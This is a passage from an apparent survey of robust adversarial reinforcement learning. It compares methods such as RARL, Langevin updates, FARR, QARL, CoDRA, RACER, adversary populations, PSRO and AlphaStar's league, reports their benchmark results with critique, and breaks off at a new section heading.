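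Extra-gradient updates fix the instability in this particular game. Each side takes a trial step, computes the gradient where the trial steps lead, and then uses that gradient to step from its original position. With steps of 0.1, the distance now shrinks by about 0.5% per update.

Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, analysed a game that defeats this cure as well:

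$$f(x, y) = x^2y^2 - xy.$$

The equilibrium is again at zero, with a score of 0. But the gradient is also zero wherever $xy = 0.5$, and the score there is −0.25. At $y = 1$, for example, $x = 0.5$ is the lowest point of the curve $x^2 - x$, so the maximising player is stuck at its worst choice. Moving to $x = -1$ would score 2, but the slope at 0.5 is zero, so a gradient update doesn't move the player. Kamalaruban and colleagues proved that from any start with $xy > 0.5$, both ordinary and extra-gradient updates end up stuck where $xy = 0.5$ if the steps are very small.

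Their remedy, Langevin sampling, adds random noise to each update. With $\theta$ for the agent's parameters, $\eta$ for the step size and $\xi$ for noise from a standard normal distribution, the agent's step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta J + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi,$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the noise level, which shrinks during training. The adversary does the same with the gradient reversed. From the stuck point $(0.5, 1)$, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, their formula gives an expected fall in $xy$ from 0.5 to about 0.489 over two steps. They describe this as moving closer to the equilibrium. However, the noise also increases the expected squared distance from it, so the result shows that noise frees the pair from the trap, not that it brings the pair to the right place.

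Kamalaruban and colleagues tested the method on eight MuJoCo tasks using the NR-MDP, in which the executed action is a blend of the agent's and the adversary's. Under changed masses and frictions, their agents earned higher returns than agents trained with ordinary or extra-gradient updates. Their agents also did well on InvertedPendulum, where the earlier action-robust method had failed. Their method had a slight advantage in the comparison because they searched 24 combinations of noise settings for it and six for each rival. They also found that noisy updates with no adversary did as well as or better than ordinary updates with one. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the noise rather than from a better solution to the game.

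### When RARL's updates fail on a linear system

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied systems simple enough for control theory to give the exact equilibrium. The state changes linearly and the costs are quadratic:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Cw_t, \qquad \text{cost} = \sum_t \big(Qx_t^2 + R_u u_t^2 - R_w w_t^2\big).$$

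The agent chooses $u_t = -Kx_t$ to lower the cost and the adversary chooses $w_t = -Lx_t$ to raise it. The last term charges the adversary for its pushes, as in Morimoto and Doya's game. (This is the form for a single state variable. The proofs cover any number.)

In the main example, each time step multiplies the state by $2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L$. If this multiplier is outside the range from −1 to 1, the state grows without limit. At the equilibrium, $K \approx -5.50$ and $L \approx 0.88$, so the multiplier is about 0.36, well within that range.

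A start at $K = -4.6$ and $L = 0$ looks safe, since the multiplier is 0.63. But when the adversary trains against this agent, $L$ keeps rising, and at about 2.47 the system becomes unstable. The adversary has no best response here, because pushing harder always pays. Whether it has one depends on how much the agent amplifies disturbances, weighted by what they cost the adversary. In this example, the amplification is

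$$\frac{0.104\sqrt{1 + K^2}}{1 - |2.7 + 0.45K|},$$

and it has to be below 1. At $K = -4.6$ it is about 1.33, while at $K = -6.6$ it is about 0.95. An agent that passes this test is "robustly stabilising", which is a stricter requirement than being stable when nobody pushes.

Even a start that passes can fail if the updates come in the wrong order. From $K = -6.6$, the researchers gave each side 100 updates per turn. The adversary found its best response, $L \approx -2.56$. The agent then trained against this frozen adversary and moved straight toward instability, because the cost formula subtracts a penalty for the adversary's actions that grows with the square of the state. For $K$ between roughly −3.5 and −2.9, this penalty exceeds the agent's own costs, so the agent can lower the total without limit by letting the state grow.

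Zhang, Hu and Başar proved that a different schedule works, in which the adversary trains to its best response, the agent makes one small update, and the adversary starts again. If the first agent is robustly stabilising and the steps are small enough, every later agent is also robustly stabilising, and the error after $N$ agent updates shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. A developer whose first agent fails the test can adjust that agent until the amplification drops below 1. With the $K = -4.6$ start adjusted this way, even single alternating updates converged. Other schedules had no such guarantee, and some that gave the adversary several updates per agent update failed from a good start.

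RARL's long turns resemble the failing schedule more than the proven one, yet Pinto and colleagues listed improved training stability among the benefits of their adversary. These findings are compatible because RARL limits the adversary's force instead of penalizing it, so the agent can't gain by driving up the adversary's penalty. The MuJoCo experiments also used limits under which the robots could still learn. The linear results show that stable training is not guaranteed.

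### Keeping the task possible

The developer still has to choose how high to set the adversary's force limit. A strong adversary may get ahead of the agent early in training, since it is easier to knock over a robot that balances badly than to learn to balance. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) warned in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that such an adversary can bias the experience the agent collects and even make the agent less robust.

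The harm can persist even when training converges. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, using a grid world where an agent searches a small platform for a hidden goal. The agent loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach the goal, for up to 20 steps, and entering the surrounding lava ends the episode with a loss of 15 points. The adversary chooses where to place the goal and learns to put it in the lava. The agent then learns to jump into the lava at once, because losing 15 points is better than losing 20 in a futile search. This is the correct response to the worst case, but it is useless if real goals are always on the platform.

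Their method, feasible adversarial robust reinforcement learning (FARR), confines the adversary to conditions in which some agent could reach a set return $\lambda$. Let $\phi$ stand for the conditions the adversary picks, such as the goal's position. The feasible set is

$$\mathcal{F}_\lambda = \big\{\phi : \max_\pi J(\pi, \phi) \ge \lambda\big\}.$$

An adversary that picks conditions outside this set receives a large penalty instead of its usual reward. In the lava game, $\lambda = -10$ rules out every goal in the lava, because the best possible return there is −15. For each candidate condition, the program trains a separate agent on that condition alone and checks whether its return reaches $\lambda$, so the developer doesn't have to list the feasible conditions in advance. The main agent then trains against a mixture of conditions that the program recalculates as the list of feasible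 conditions grows.

Lanier and colleagues also tested FARR on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, where the adversary chose the distribution of random sideways pushes on the robot's torso. They measured each agent's lowest return over all feasible conditions, at three values of $\lambda$ per task. Training against an unrestricted adversary consistently failed because the adversary made the tasks practically impossible. Domain randomisation came close to FARR on Hopper at the highest $\lambda$, but elsewhere it left the agent vulnerable to some feasible condition.

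The test favoured FARR, because it counted exactly the conditions that met $\lambda$ and only FARR had used $\lambda$ in training. FARR also needs a lot of compute, since it requires an extra agent for every condition it considers. It found those conditions by random search over two numbers, which wouldn't scale to an adversary that reacts at every step. Still, a developer may find it easier to say what return a robot should achieve than what force it should withstand.

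Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, instead rewarded the adversary for leaving the task solvable. Their adversary maximises

$$-\alpha\, J(\pi, \nu) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \nu).$$

The second term is the best return any agent could get against this adversary. The program estimates it by training another agent, the oracle. At $\alpha = 1$ the adversary minimises the agent's return. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it maximises the agent's regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. An impossible task then gives the adversary no reward, because the oracle fails too.

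The researchers also changed the agent's updates by treating training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. The agent is the leader, and its gradient accounts for how the adversary's best response will change. For example, suppose the adversary in the leaning game is penalized for pushing, so that the score is $xy + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$. Its best response is $y = -x$, which leaves the agent with $-\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$. An agent that accounts for this moves straight to $x = 0$ instead of reacting to each change in $y$. However, the calculation requires second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of network parameters.

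One of their tests simulated a car merging onto a highway. An adversary that only minimised the agent's return learned within about 20 iterations to block the lane, and the agent learned only to drive to the end of the ramp. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent learned to merge and then immediately change lanes again, away from the other car. When the researchers varied how aggressively the other car drove, this agent earned far higher rewards than agents trained against the blocking adversary or with no adversary.

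The second task was a simulated lunar lander whose commands took effect late. The method beat the rival updates at delays of up to three steps. Values of 0.4 and 0.5 for $\alpha$ worked well, but at 0.6 the agent was overcautious. Because the useful range was so narrow, it helps that an automatic rule for setting $\alpha$ did about as well as the best fixed values.

Lanier and colleagues also compared FARR with a regret objective, which usually did worse. In the lava game, the regret objective put most goals on the platform but not in the hardest places. Regret selects situations where better behaviour would make the most difference, which aren't necessarily the hardest ones an agent can still solve.

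### Starting with a clumsy adversary

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, gave the adversary its full force from the beginning but made it use that force badly. In their method, quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), the adversary chooses action $b$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\nu(b \mid s) \propto \exp\!\big(-Q(s, b)/\tau\big),$$

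where $Q(s, b)$ is the agent's expected return after that action and $\tau$ is a temperature. If one of two possible pushes costs the agent 1 point more than the other, the adversary picks the more harmful one 52% of the time at $\tau = 10$, 73% at $\tau = 1$ and almost always at $\tau = 0.1$. Training starts at a high temperature, so the agent can learn its task under nearly random pushes. The program then lowers the temperature in small steps, as long as the agent's return stays above a set threshold.

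The researchers compared QARL with several other methods on 15 MuJoCo tasks. After training each agent, they froze it and trained a new adversary against it. They also measured the agents' returns with no adversary but with altered physical properties, such as mass and friction. The table gives average changes relative to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, trained without an adversary.

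| Method | Performance against a fresh adversary | Return under altered physics |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin sampling | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force raised on a fixed schedule (CAT) | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force raised as the agent improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

QARL was the only method to improve on SAC in both columns. Langevin sampling did better than RARL under altered physics, in line with its original tests, but did worse than RARL against a fresh adversary.

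The force schedules also make training easier at first, and one of them even used the same rule for progress as QARL, but it still did worse than SAC. Perhaps this is because a skilful adversary with little force exposes the agent to a narrower range of disturbances early on than a clumsy one with full force. In a further test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze against the wind. The QARL agent learned to brace one leg against the ground and could withstand wind four times as strong as in training, while the RARL agent failed.

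### Charging the adversary for force

The most recent methods return to the idea of limiting the adversary through its reward. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) have the two learners compete over a ratio, in a method they call cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA):

$$\frac{D}{W} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t \|w_t\|^2\big]}.$$

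Here $c_t$ is the agent's cost at time $t$ and $w_t$ is the adversary's force. To simplify the gradients, Lee and Lee take the logarithm of the ratio. The adversary then follows

$$\frac{\nabla D}{D} - \frac{\nabla W}{W},$$

so a larger push is worthwhile only if it raises the agent's cost by a larger percentage than it raises the squared force. Doubling every push, for example, quadruples $W$ and pays only if the agent's cost more than quadruples. Morimoto and Doya's method needs a developer to set the price of force, whereas here the price adjusts itself.

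The agent's own update ignores $W$ and only lowers $D$, so the agent can't gain by provoking the adversary into pushing more, as it could in the linear example. But $D$ is above zero even when nobody pushes, so the adversary could make the ratio as large as it likes by hardly pushing at all. In practice, the program adds 1 to each denominator in the gradient, mainly to avoid dividing by numbers near zero, and this also removes the adversary's incentive to stop pushing.

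Lee and Lee trained 20 agents per method on a single and a double pendulum, each balanced on a cart. During training, the adversary's force could not exceed 5. At test time, they removed the adversary and applied a constant sideways force. The table gives the average cost on the double pendulum, where lower is better.

| Test force | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
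| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

The other methods were standard training, domain randomisation, RARL, the two action-robust games and training under random forces. At a force of 4, CoDRA's agents fell in 8% of episodes, while agents trained with the other methods, excluding random forces, fell in 54% to 100%. At a force of 6, which is beyond the training range, CoDRA's agents fell in 78% of episodes, and their advantage over RARL shrank to 9%, which is only marginally significant.

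CoDRA also had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of link masses. The exception was a light lower link with a heavy upper one, where its cost was 6.17, against 1.65 for the PR-MDP, the game in which the adversary sometimes takes over completely. Averaged over all nine combinations, CoDRA's cost was 0.89, against 1.28 for random forces, but this difference could be due to chance.

On the single pendulum, CoDRA had no advantage. With no force its cost was 1.91, compared with 0.59 for RARL, and at a force of 6, beyond that task's training limit of 2.5, it was 34.1 compared with 28.5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Lee and Lee suggest that restraining the adversary helps most where a fall is hard to recover from, but results from two pendulums are weak evidence for this. Their RARL agents also trained in alternating blocks of ten episodes, while CoDRA updated the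 agent and the adversary at every step. The order of updates can determine whether training works at all, so the ratio may not explain all of the gain over RARL.

### Easing off when the agent is in danger

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, argue that pushing a robot that is already falling teaches it little. Their method, RACER, gives the adversary the reward

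$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\big(r + R(s)\big),$$

where $r$ is the agent's reward and $R(s)$ measures how much danger the agent is in. For a walking robot, $R(s)$ rises as the torso drops below a set height, for example. The adversary therefore loses reward when the agent is close to falling. In a test on the walker, easing off in dangerous states led to higher and steadier returns than ignoring the danger, while pushing harder in those states severely destabilised training.

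RACER also changes how the agent learns by adding a small penalty for disagreement between the two networks that SAC trains to estimate the return. SAC uses the lower estimate because a single network tends to be too optimistic. Under attack, the two networks can disagree widely, which makes the lower estimate far too pessimistic.

The researchers built RACER on QARL and trained five agents per method on four tasks. They then froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it. The table gives average returns, with SAC as a reference that faced no adversary.

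| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, not attacked | 260.9 | 119.1 | 275.0 | 498.5 |
| RARL | 257.7 | 153.4 | 268.1 | 497.8 |
| Langevin sampling | 233.3 | 135.0 | 227.4 | 238.0 |
| CAT | 229.1 | 144.0 | 192.5 | 301.1 |
| QARL | 253.5 | 145.3 | 292.9 | 498.3 |
| RACER | 299.9 | 190.1 | 310.1 | 498.5 |

RACER beat the next best attacked method by 16% on Walker-Run, 24% on Hopper-Stand and 6% on Cheetah-Run. On Cartpole-Balance it tied with QARL and RARL near the maximum of 500, so the scores there are weak evidence of which of the three is most robust.

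The other gains are uncertain too. On Walker-Run, RACER led RARL by 42 points, but both methods' returns had standard deviations of about 50 across only five agents. On Hopper-Stand, RACER's standard deviation was as large as its average return. RACER scored higher under attack than SAC did without an attack, so part of its gain may come from learning the tasks better rather than from becoming harder to disrupt. Unlike the other methods, it also relies on danger thresholds that the researchers set by hand for each robot.

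QARL's lead over RARL largely disappeared in this test, even though Wu, Zhang and colleagues used QARL's original code and settings. QARL did better than RARL on Cheetah-Run, slightly worse on Walker-Run and Hopper-Stand, and about the same on Cartpole-Balance. The low scores for Langevin sampling and CAT are harder to interpret, because their adversaries acted through the agent's own controls in training, while the other methods' adversaries applied outside forces.

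## Is one adversary enough?

Even with stable updates and a sensible force limit, nearly all the methods above train the agent against one adversary at a time. The agent can learn to beat that adversary and still lose to the next one. In some games this happens because the equilibrium requires the adversary to choose at random between whole strategies, which one standard policy network can't do.

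### A wind from the north or the south

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with the example of a robot that has to walk east while an adversary supplies a wind from the north or the south. With payoffs invented here for illustration, leaning into the wind earns 10 if the robot gets the direction right and 0 if it gets it wrong, while walking carefully earns 7 in either wind.

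| Robot's policy | North wind | South wind |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 |
| Walk carefully | 7 | 7 |

In a north wind, the robot's best response is to lean north. The adversary's best response to that is a south wind, which cuts the return to 0. The robot then learns to lean south, the adversary goes back to a north wind, and the cycle starts again. The cycle never includes careful walking, because leaning gives a higher return whenever the wind's direction is known.

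Let $p$ be the probability of a north wind. Leaning north earns $10p$ on average, leaning south earns $10(1-p)$, and careful walking earns 7, so careful walking is the best response whenever $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the robot trains against two equally likely adversaries, one for each wind, leaning earns only 5. Careful walking and this even mix of winds form a Nash equilibrium, since the adversary can't push a careful robot below 7. The adversary can hold a robot that always leans the same way to 0, so that robot's exploitability is 7.

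Giving a single adversary a random policy doesn't solve the problem. In continuous control, a standard policy network outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution and draws a new action from it at every time step. If the spread is small, the robot can predict the wind and lean into it. If the spread is large and centered on zero, the gusts mostly cancel out. When independent gusts have a typical size of 1, their average over 100 steps has a typical size of only 0.1. Neither policy prepares the robot for a strong wind that blows from one side for a whole episode. For that, the adversary would have to pick a direction at random at the start of the episode and keep it.

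### Training against a population

Vinitsky and colleagues' method, robustness via adversary populations (RAP), makes that random choice by drawing from several adversaries. Their networks differ at first only in their random starting weights. At the start of each episode, the program draws one of the $n$ adversaries with equal probability, and that adversary plays the whole episode. After a batch of episodes, the agent learns from all of them and each adversary learns only from its own. The updates use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that, like TRPO, keeps each change to a policy small. The objective is

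$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu_1, \dots, \nu_n} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, \nu_i).$$

This formula does not reward the adversaries for differing from one another. If each could jump to its best response, they would all respond to a robot leaning north with a south wind, and the cycle would return. RAP therefore depends on adversaries that learn gradually from different starting points, so that some still push one way after others have switched. Vinitsky and colleagues considered adding an explicit reward for diversity but found that random starting weights and noisy gradients were sufficient for their tasks.

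In the experiments, the adversary added its own motor commands to the agent's, at up to a quarter of the agent's maximum. The researchers trained agents from ten random seeds per setting, then swapped adversaries between runs. Agents trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs, while agents trained with three adversaries generally did well against both their own and those from other runs.

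The swap is a milder test than training a fresh adversary, because an adversary from another run has never practised against the agent it meets. The scores for three adversaries are also averaged over all three, which could hide a bad result against one. Adversaries in a population may also be weaker, since each plays only a share of the episodes.

Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that last possibility and point to tests with altered physics as evidence that the robustness is real. They chose training settings using validation tests that varied the mass of the torso and the friction of the whole scene. In eight held-out tests, they gave some parts of the scene high friction and the rest low friction. The table shows average returns.

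| Task and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah, validation | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 | 3864 |
| HalfCheetah, held-out | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant, validation | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 | 6743 |
| Ant, held-out | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

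On Hopper, training against three adversaries instead of one raised the return by 86% in validation and by 75% in the held-out tests. On HalfCheetah, using five adversaries instead of one raised it by 13% in both. On Ant, populations of adversaries never raised the return by more than about 2% over a single adversary.

The Hopper gain was also uneven. In five of the held-out tests, agents trained with three adversaries earned over 2000, compared with about 1150 for agents trained with one. In the other three tests, they earned about 600, hardly more than the roughly 550 earned by agents trained with no adversary, while agents trained with domain randomisation earned nearly 1700. Training against the population apparently prepared agents for some kinds of friction change but not others.

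Domain randomisation had an advantage in validation because its agents had trained on the same ranges of mass and friction used to test them. It beat the populations of adversaries on Hopper and Ant but did far worse than ordinary training on HalfCheetah, where friction ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent had learned to do well at low friction at the expense of its performance elsewhere. When the researchers changed the range to 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method. A population is therefore most useful to developers who can't choose a good range, since those who can may do better without an adversary.

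### The disagreement with RARL

Pinto and colleagues found that RARL's single adversary made Hopper more robust to changes in mass and friction. In the RAP experiments, the benefit was inconsistent. A single adversary lowered Hopper's validation return by 7% but nearly doubled its held-out return, from 472 to 913.

Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from where the adversary acts. RARL's designers chose by hand where the adversary applied force, such as the hopper's foot, whereas the RAP adversaries could only add to the motor commands. This is plausible because a force on the foot probably resembles a change in friction more closely than extra torque at a joint does. But the two teams also used different learning algorithms, which might explain the difference instead.

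Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) partly tested this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*. Their adversaries applied the same kind of forces as RARL's, and they trained agents with both TRPO, as in RARL, and PPO, as in RAP. They compared a single adversary, a population of ten sampled equally as in RAP, and their own method, ROLAH, which concentrates on the three most harmful of ten. They then froze each agent and trained new adversaries against it from ten random seeds. The table gives normalised returns under these attacks.

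| Task and algorithm | One adversary | Ten, sampled equally | Ten, worst three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TRPO | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah, TRPO | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Walker2d, TRPO | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Hopper agents trained with no adversary scored 0.42 with TRPO and 0.65 with PPO, so one adversary pushing on the body helped with either algorithm, as the conjecture about forces predicts. However, whether one adversary or an equally sampled population did better on Hopper depended on the algorithm, so the placement of forces can't be the whole explanation. On the other two tasks, the two approaches scored within 0.05 of each other.

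These results weaken the case for RAP but don't settle the dispute. With RARL's forces, ten adversaries gave no reliable advantage over one. But the scores are noisy, with standard deviations as high as 0.43. The population-trained walker also scored only 0.43 with TRPO when nothing disturbed it, half the standard agent's score, so it may never have learned to walk properly.

### Populations in two-player games

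An opponent in a game can usually interfere with an agent in more ways than an adversary that can only push it. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested populations of opponents in two such games, because opponents trained against a finished self-play agent can often beat it. First, $n$ opponents train against the frozen agent, then the agent trains against all the frozen opponents, and the cycle repeats. Each opponent trains for as many steps as the agent, so the total is $n+1$ times the agent's training steps. RAP instead divides a fixed number of steps among its adversaries.

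One of the games was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid with obstacles and try to hit each other with a light beam. Each hit gives the shooter one point and takes one from the other player. Czempin and Gleave trained agents for 25 million steps against 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents. They then trained new attackers against each frozen agent and measured how many steps an attacker needed before it scored more points than it lost.

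Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average against self-play agents, and almost twice as many against agents trained with 80 opponents. The results were noisy, and the gains became smaller as the number of opponents grew.

The defender needs far more training to gain this protection than the attacker needs to overcome it. With 80 opponents, the defender trains for $81 \times 25$ million steps, or about 2 billion, to raise the number of steps the attacker needs from under 15 million to under 30 million. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against self-play agents, the attackers' average score fell after 20 million steps, perhaps because their training became unstable. Czempin and Gleave argue that a delay can still be worthwhile if the developer limits how often outsiders can play against the agent.

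The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, one of which is the target. The agent has to work out which one by watching, while the other player already knows. Attackers could mislead a self-play agent only after the researchers added a channel for sending signals. These signals had no effect on the game, and a perfect player would ignore them.

With that channel, an attacker earned almost twice as much against a self-play agent as its ordinary opponent did. Attackers trained for 25 million steps did no better against population-trained agents than the opponents from training did. Training against two opponents protected the agent about as well as training against 4, 8 or 16. Attackers trained for 50 million steps did somewhat better, but the attack remained weak.

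Czempin and Gleave think the populations needed different sizes because Simple Push allows only a handful of broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows many variations. When Vinitsky and colleagues tried RAP with up to eleven adversaries on Hopper, the held-out return peaked at three and then generally declined. They suspected that each adversary in a large population got too little training. But in Simple Push every opponent was fully trained and the benefit still stopped at two, so a shortage of distinct strategies could also be part of the reason for the decline on Hopper.

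### Keeping old opponents

A population that trains alongside the agent contains only current adversaries. If all of them drop a tactic, the agent may forget how to handle it. For example, in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), a wind-farm controller and an adversary that corrupts its sensors trained in successive rounds. The controller from the ninth round had forgotten how to run the farm when the sensors worked normally. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that chase each other, lists forgetting, cycling and the collapse of one side among the known failures of simple self-play.

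Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed both problems by storing every policy that either player learns. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeats these steps:

1. The program plays each player's stored policies against the other's and enters the average payoffs in a table.
2. From the table, it calculates a meta-strategy for each player, which assigns a probability to each stored policy.
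3. Each player trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the other player's meta-strategy. Those opponents stay frozen, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can do this.
4. The new policies join the stored ones.

The wind example shows why this can escape a cycle. Suppose each meta-strategy is an equilibrium of the current table, and the program starts with one robot policy, leaning north, and one adversary, the north wind. In the first round, the adversary adds the south wind. In the second, the south wind is the adversary's best choice from the table, so the robot adds leaning south. The table now contains two leans and two winds, and at its equilibrium each wind has probability one half. The robot's best response to that mixture is careful walking, which it adds in the third round, and after that neither side can improve.

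The meta-strategy determines how PSRO behaves. Putting all the probability on the latest stored opponent brings back the cycle of best responses. Giving every past opponent the same probability is fictitious play, an old method from game theory. Using the table's equilibrium, as above, is the double oracle method. Lanctot and colleagues warned that agents trained this way may play badly against opponents that the equilibrium never uses, so they gave every stored policy at least a small probability.

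They tested the approach on a version of Laser Tag in which a player who is hit loses no points. When they swapped players between separate training runs, the combined score of players that had learned independently fell by 34% on the smallest map and 72% on the largest. With a faster approximation of PSRO that trained ten levels of policies in parallel, the score fell by 5.5% and 15%. On the largest map, it fell by 25% with three levels and 16% with five, so the first few levels gave most of the benefit. The combined score measures how well players do with players from other training runs, not how much harm a dedicated attacker could do.

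A small poker game allowed a stricter test because researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in it. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of a neural network version of fictitious play, but it levelled off at a higher value. PSRO won more against fixed, weaker opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that it gives up some safety at equilibrium to adapt better to its opponents.

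### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used the same idea on a much larger scale. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a league of twelve learners, with frozen copies of them regularly added as further opponents.

Three of the learners were main agents, one for each of the game's playable races. They played partly against themselves and partly against past players, with more games against those that beat them most often. For example, if three past players won 60%, 30% and 10% of their games against a main agent, the simplest version of this rule would give them the same shares of its games against past players. Fictitious play would give each a third, even the one the agent already beats 90% of the time.

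Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The program periodically reset exploiters to a network trained on human games, which encouraged them to find new strategies. An exploiter didn't have to be a good all-round player. DeepMind (2019) compares it to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everyone.

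Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of the exploiters in smaller experiments with one map and one race. With main agents alone, the whole league scored 6% on a measure of resistance to exploitation. The score rose to 35% with main exploiters added and to 62% with both kinds of exploiter. Across the same three setups, the main agent's rating rose from 1540 to 1693 and then 1824.

They also compared ways of choosing opponents when training used no exploiters. Agents trained by pure self-play reached a rating of 1519, compared with 1143 for fictitious play, but they forgot more. Their average win rate against the past version they did worst against was 46%, compared with about 70% for the methods that included past players. Mixing self-play with games against the harder past opponents gave both a high rating and little forgetting.

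The full league trained for 44 days, with 32 specialised chips for each learner, and produced almost 900 players. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. It played its rated games under anonymous accounts, so they didn't test what people could do after repeated practice against it. The main agent later proved fragile against some uncommon strategies, so even a league this large left weaknesses.

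Smaller projects have used similar ways of choosing opponents. Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, 2025) trained one drone to pursue and another to evade, using frozen opponents from earlier stages of training. Sampling these opponents equally or favoring difficult ones gave higher average success across the two roles than training against the latest opponent. The policies also worked on real 40-gram drones in 42 flights without further training.

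*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach Using Asymmetric Self-Play for Robust Multirobot Flocking* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to robots that must move as a group while a disturber interferes. Once the robots move on to training against the pool of past disturbers, the program adjusts how often it draws each one according to performance. The robots did better than those trained with other methods, and the researchers also deployed the system on real robots. But the system has other new parts, including a module that learns how the environment changes, so we can't credit its overall advantage to the pool alone.

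### Number, variety or strength

Adding adversaries usually changes several things at once. For example, AlphaStar's exploiters made the league larger and more varied, and also targeted specific weaknesses.

Dong and colleagues proved that when every adversary searches for the worst attack, the best possible solution is the same for a population as for a single adversary. A population can help only by making that solution easier to find. If each adversary has a 20% chance of finding a near-worst attack, at least one of ten independent adversaries will find one with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Likewise, in the wind example, careful walking has the best worst case even with one adversary, but training that alternates between best responses never finds it.

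Having one strong adversary among ten helps less if the agent mostly trains against the other nine. Suppose the reward for careful walking were 4 instead of 7, and the robot faced two fixed, equally likely winds. Leaning one way would get 5 on average, so a robot trained to maximize its average reward would lean and get 0 in one of the winds. A robot trained to maximize its worst-case reward across the two winds would walk carefully and get 4 in both.

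ROLAH is a compromise between the average and the worst case, much like EPOpt's focus on the worst fraction of environments. In each round, it estimates the agent's return against all ten adversaries and updates only the three most harmful. It then ranks the adversaries again and trains the agent against the three that are now most harmful. In the tests with fresh adversaries, ROLAH beat equal sampling in all six comparisons. It beat a single adversary in five and nearly tied it in the sixth.

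In a further test on Hopper, Dong and colleagues updated all ten adversaries instead of the worst three. The score against a fresh adversary fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and the agent did badly even against the worst adversary from its own training. Both versions had ten adversaries, so the number of adversaries can't explain the difference. Their strength is the obvious explanation, but variety may have contributed, because when only three are updated in a round, the other seven can preserve older tactics.

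Evidence from StarCraft also favours better adversaries over more of them. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* replaced AlphaStar's exploiters with ones that each pursue a given goal, and these were much better at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the league. But having different goals also makes the exploiters more varied, so here too it is hard to separate the effect of better adversaries from that of more varied ones.

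Vinitsky and colleagues proposed giving a single adversary a random input, which would help to separate these explanations. If the input stayed the same throughout an episode, one network could learn to send a north wind for some values and a south wind for others. If that worked as well as a population, it would mean that the agent needs an adversary that can commit to different strategies, regardless of the number of networks.

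## Can an agent be protected against opponents trained to beat it?

In a competitive game, an attacker can play as the opponent and train a policy, called an adversarial policy, to beat one particular agent using only moves the rules allow. It doesn't need to push a robot or tamper with its controls. In Laser Tag, training an agent against a population of opponents slowed such attacks, but attackers that trained for long enough still won.

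### Why the attacker has the easier problem

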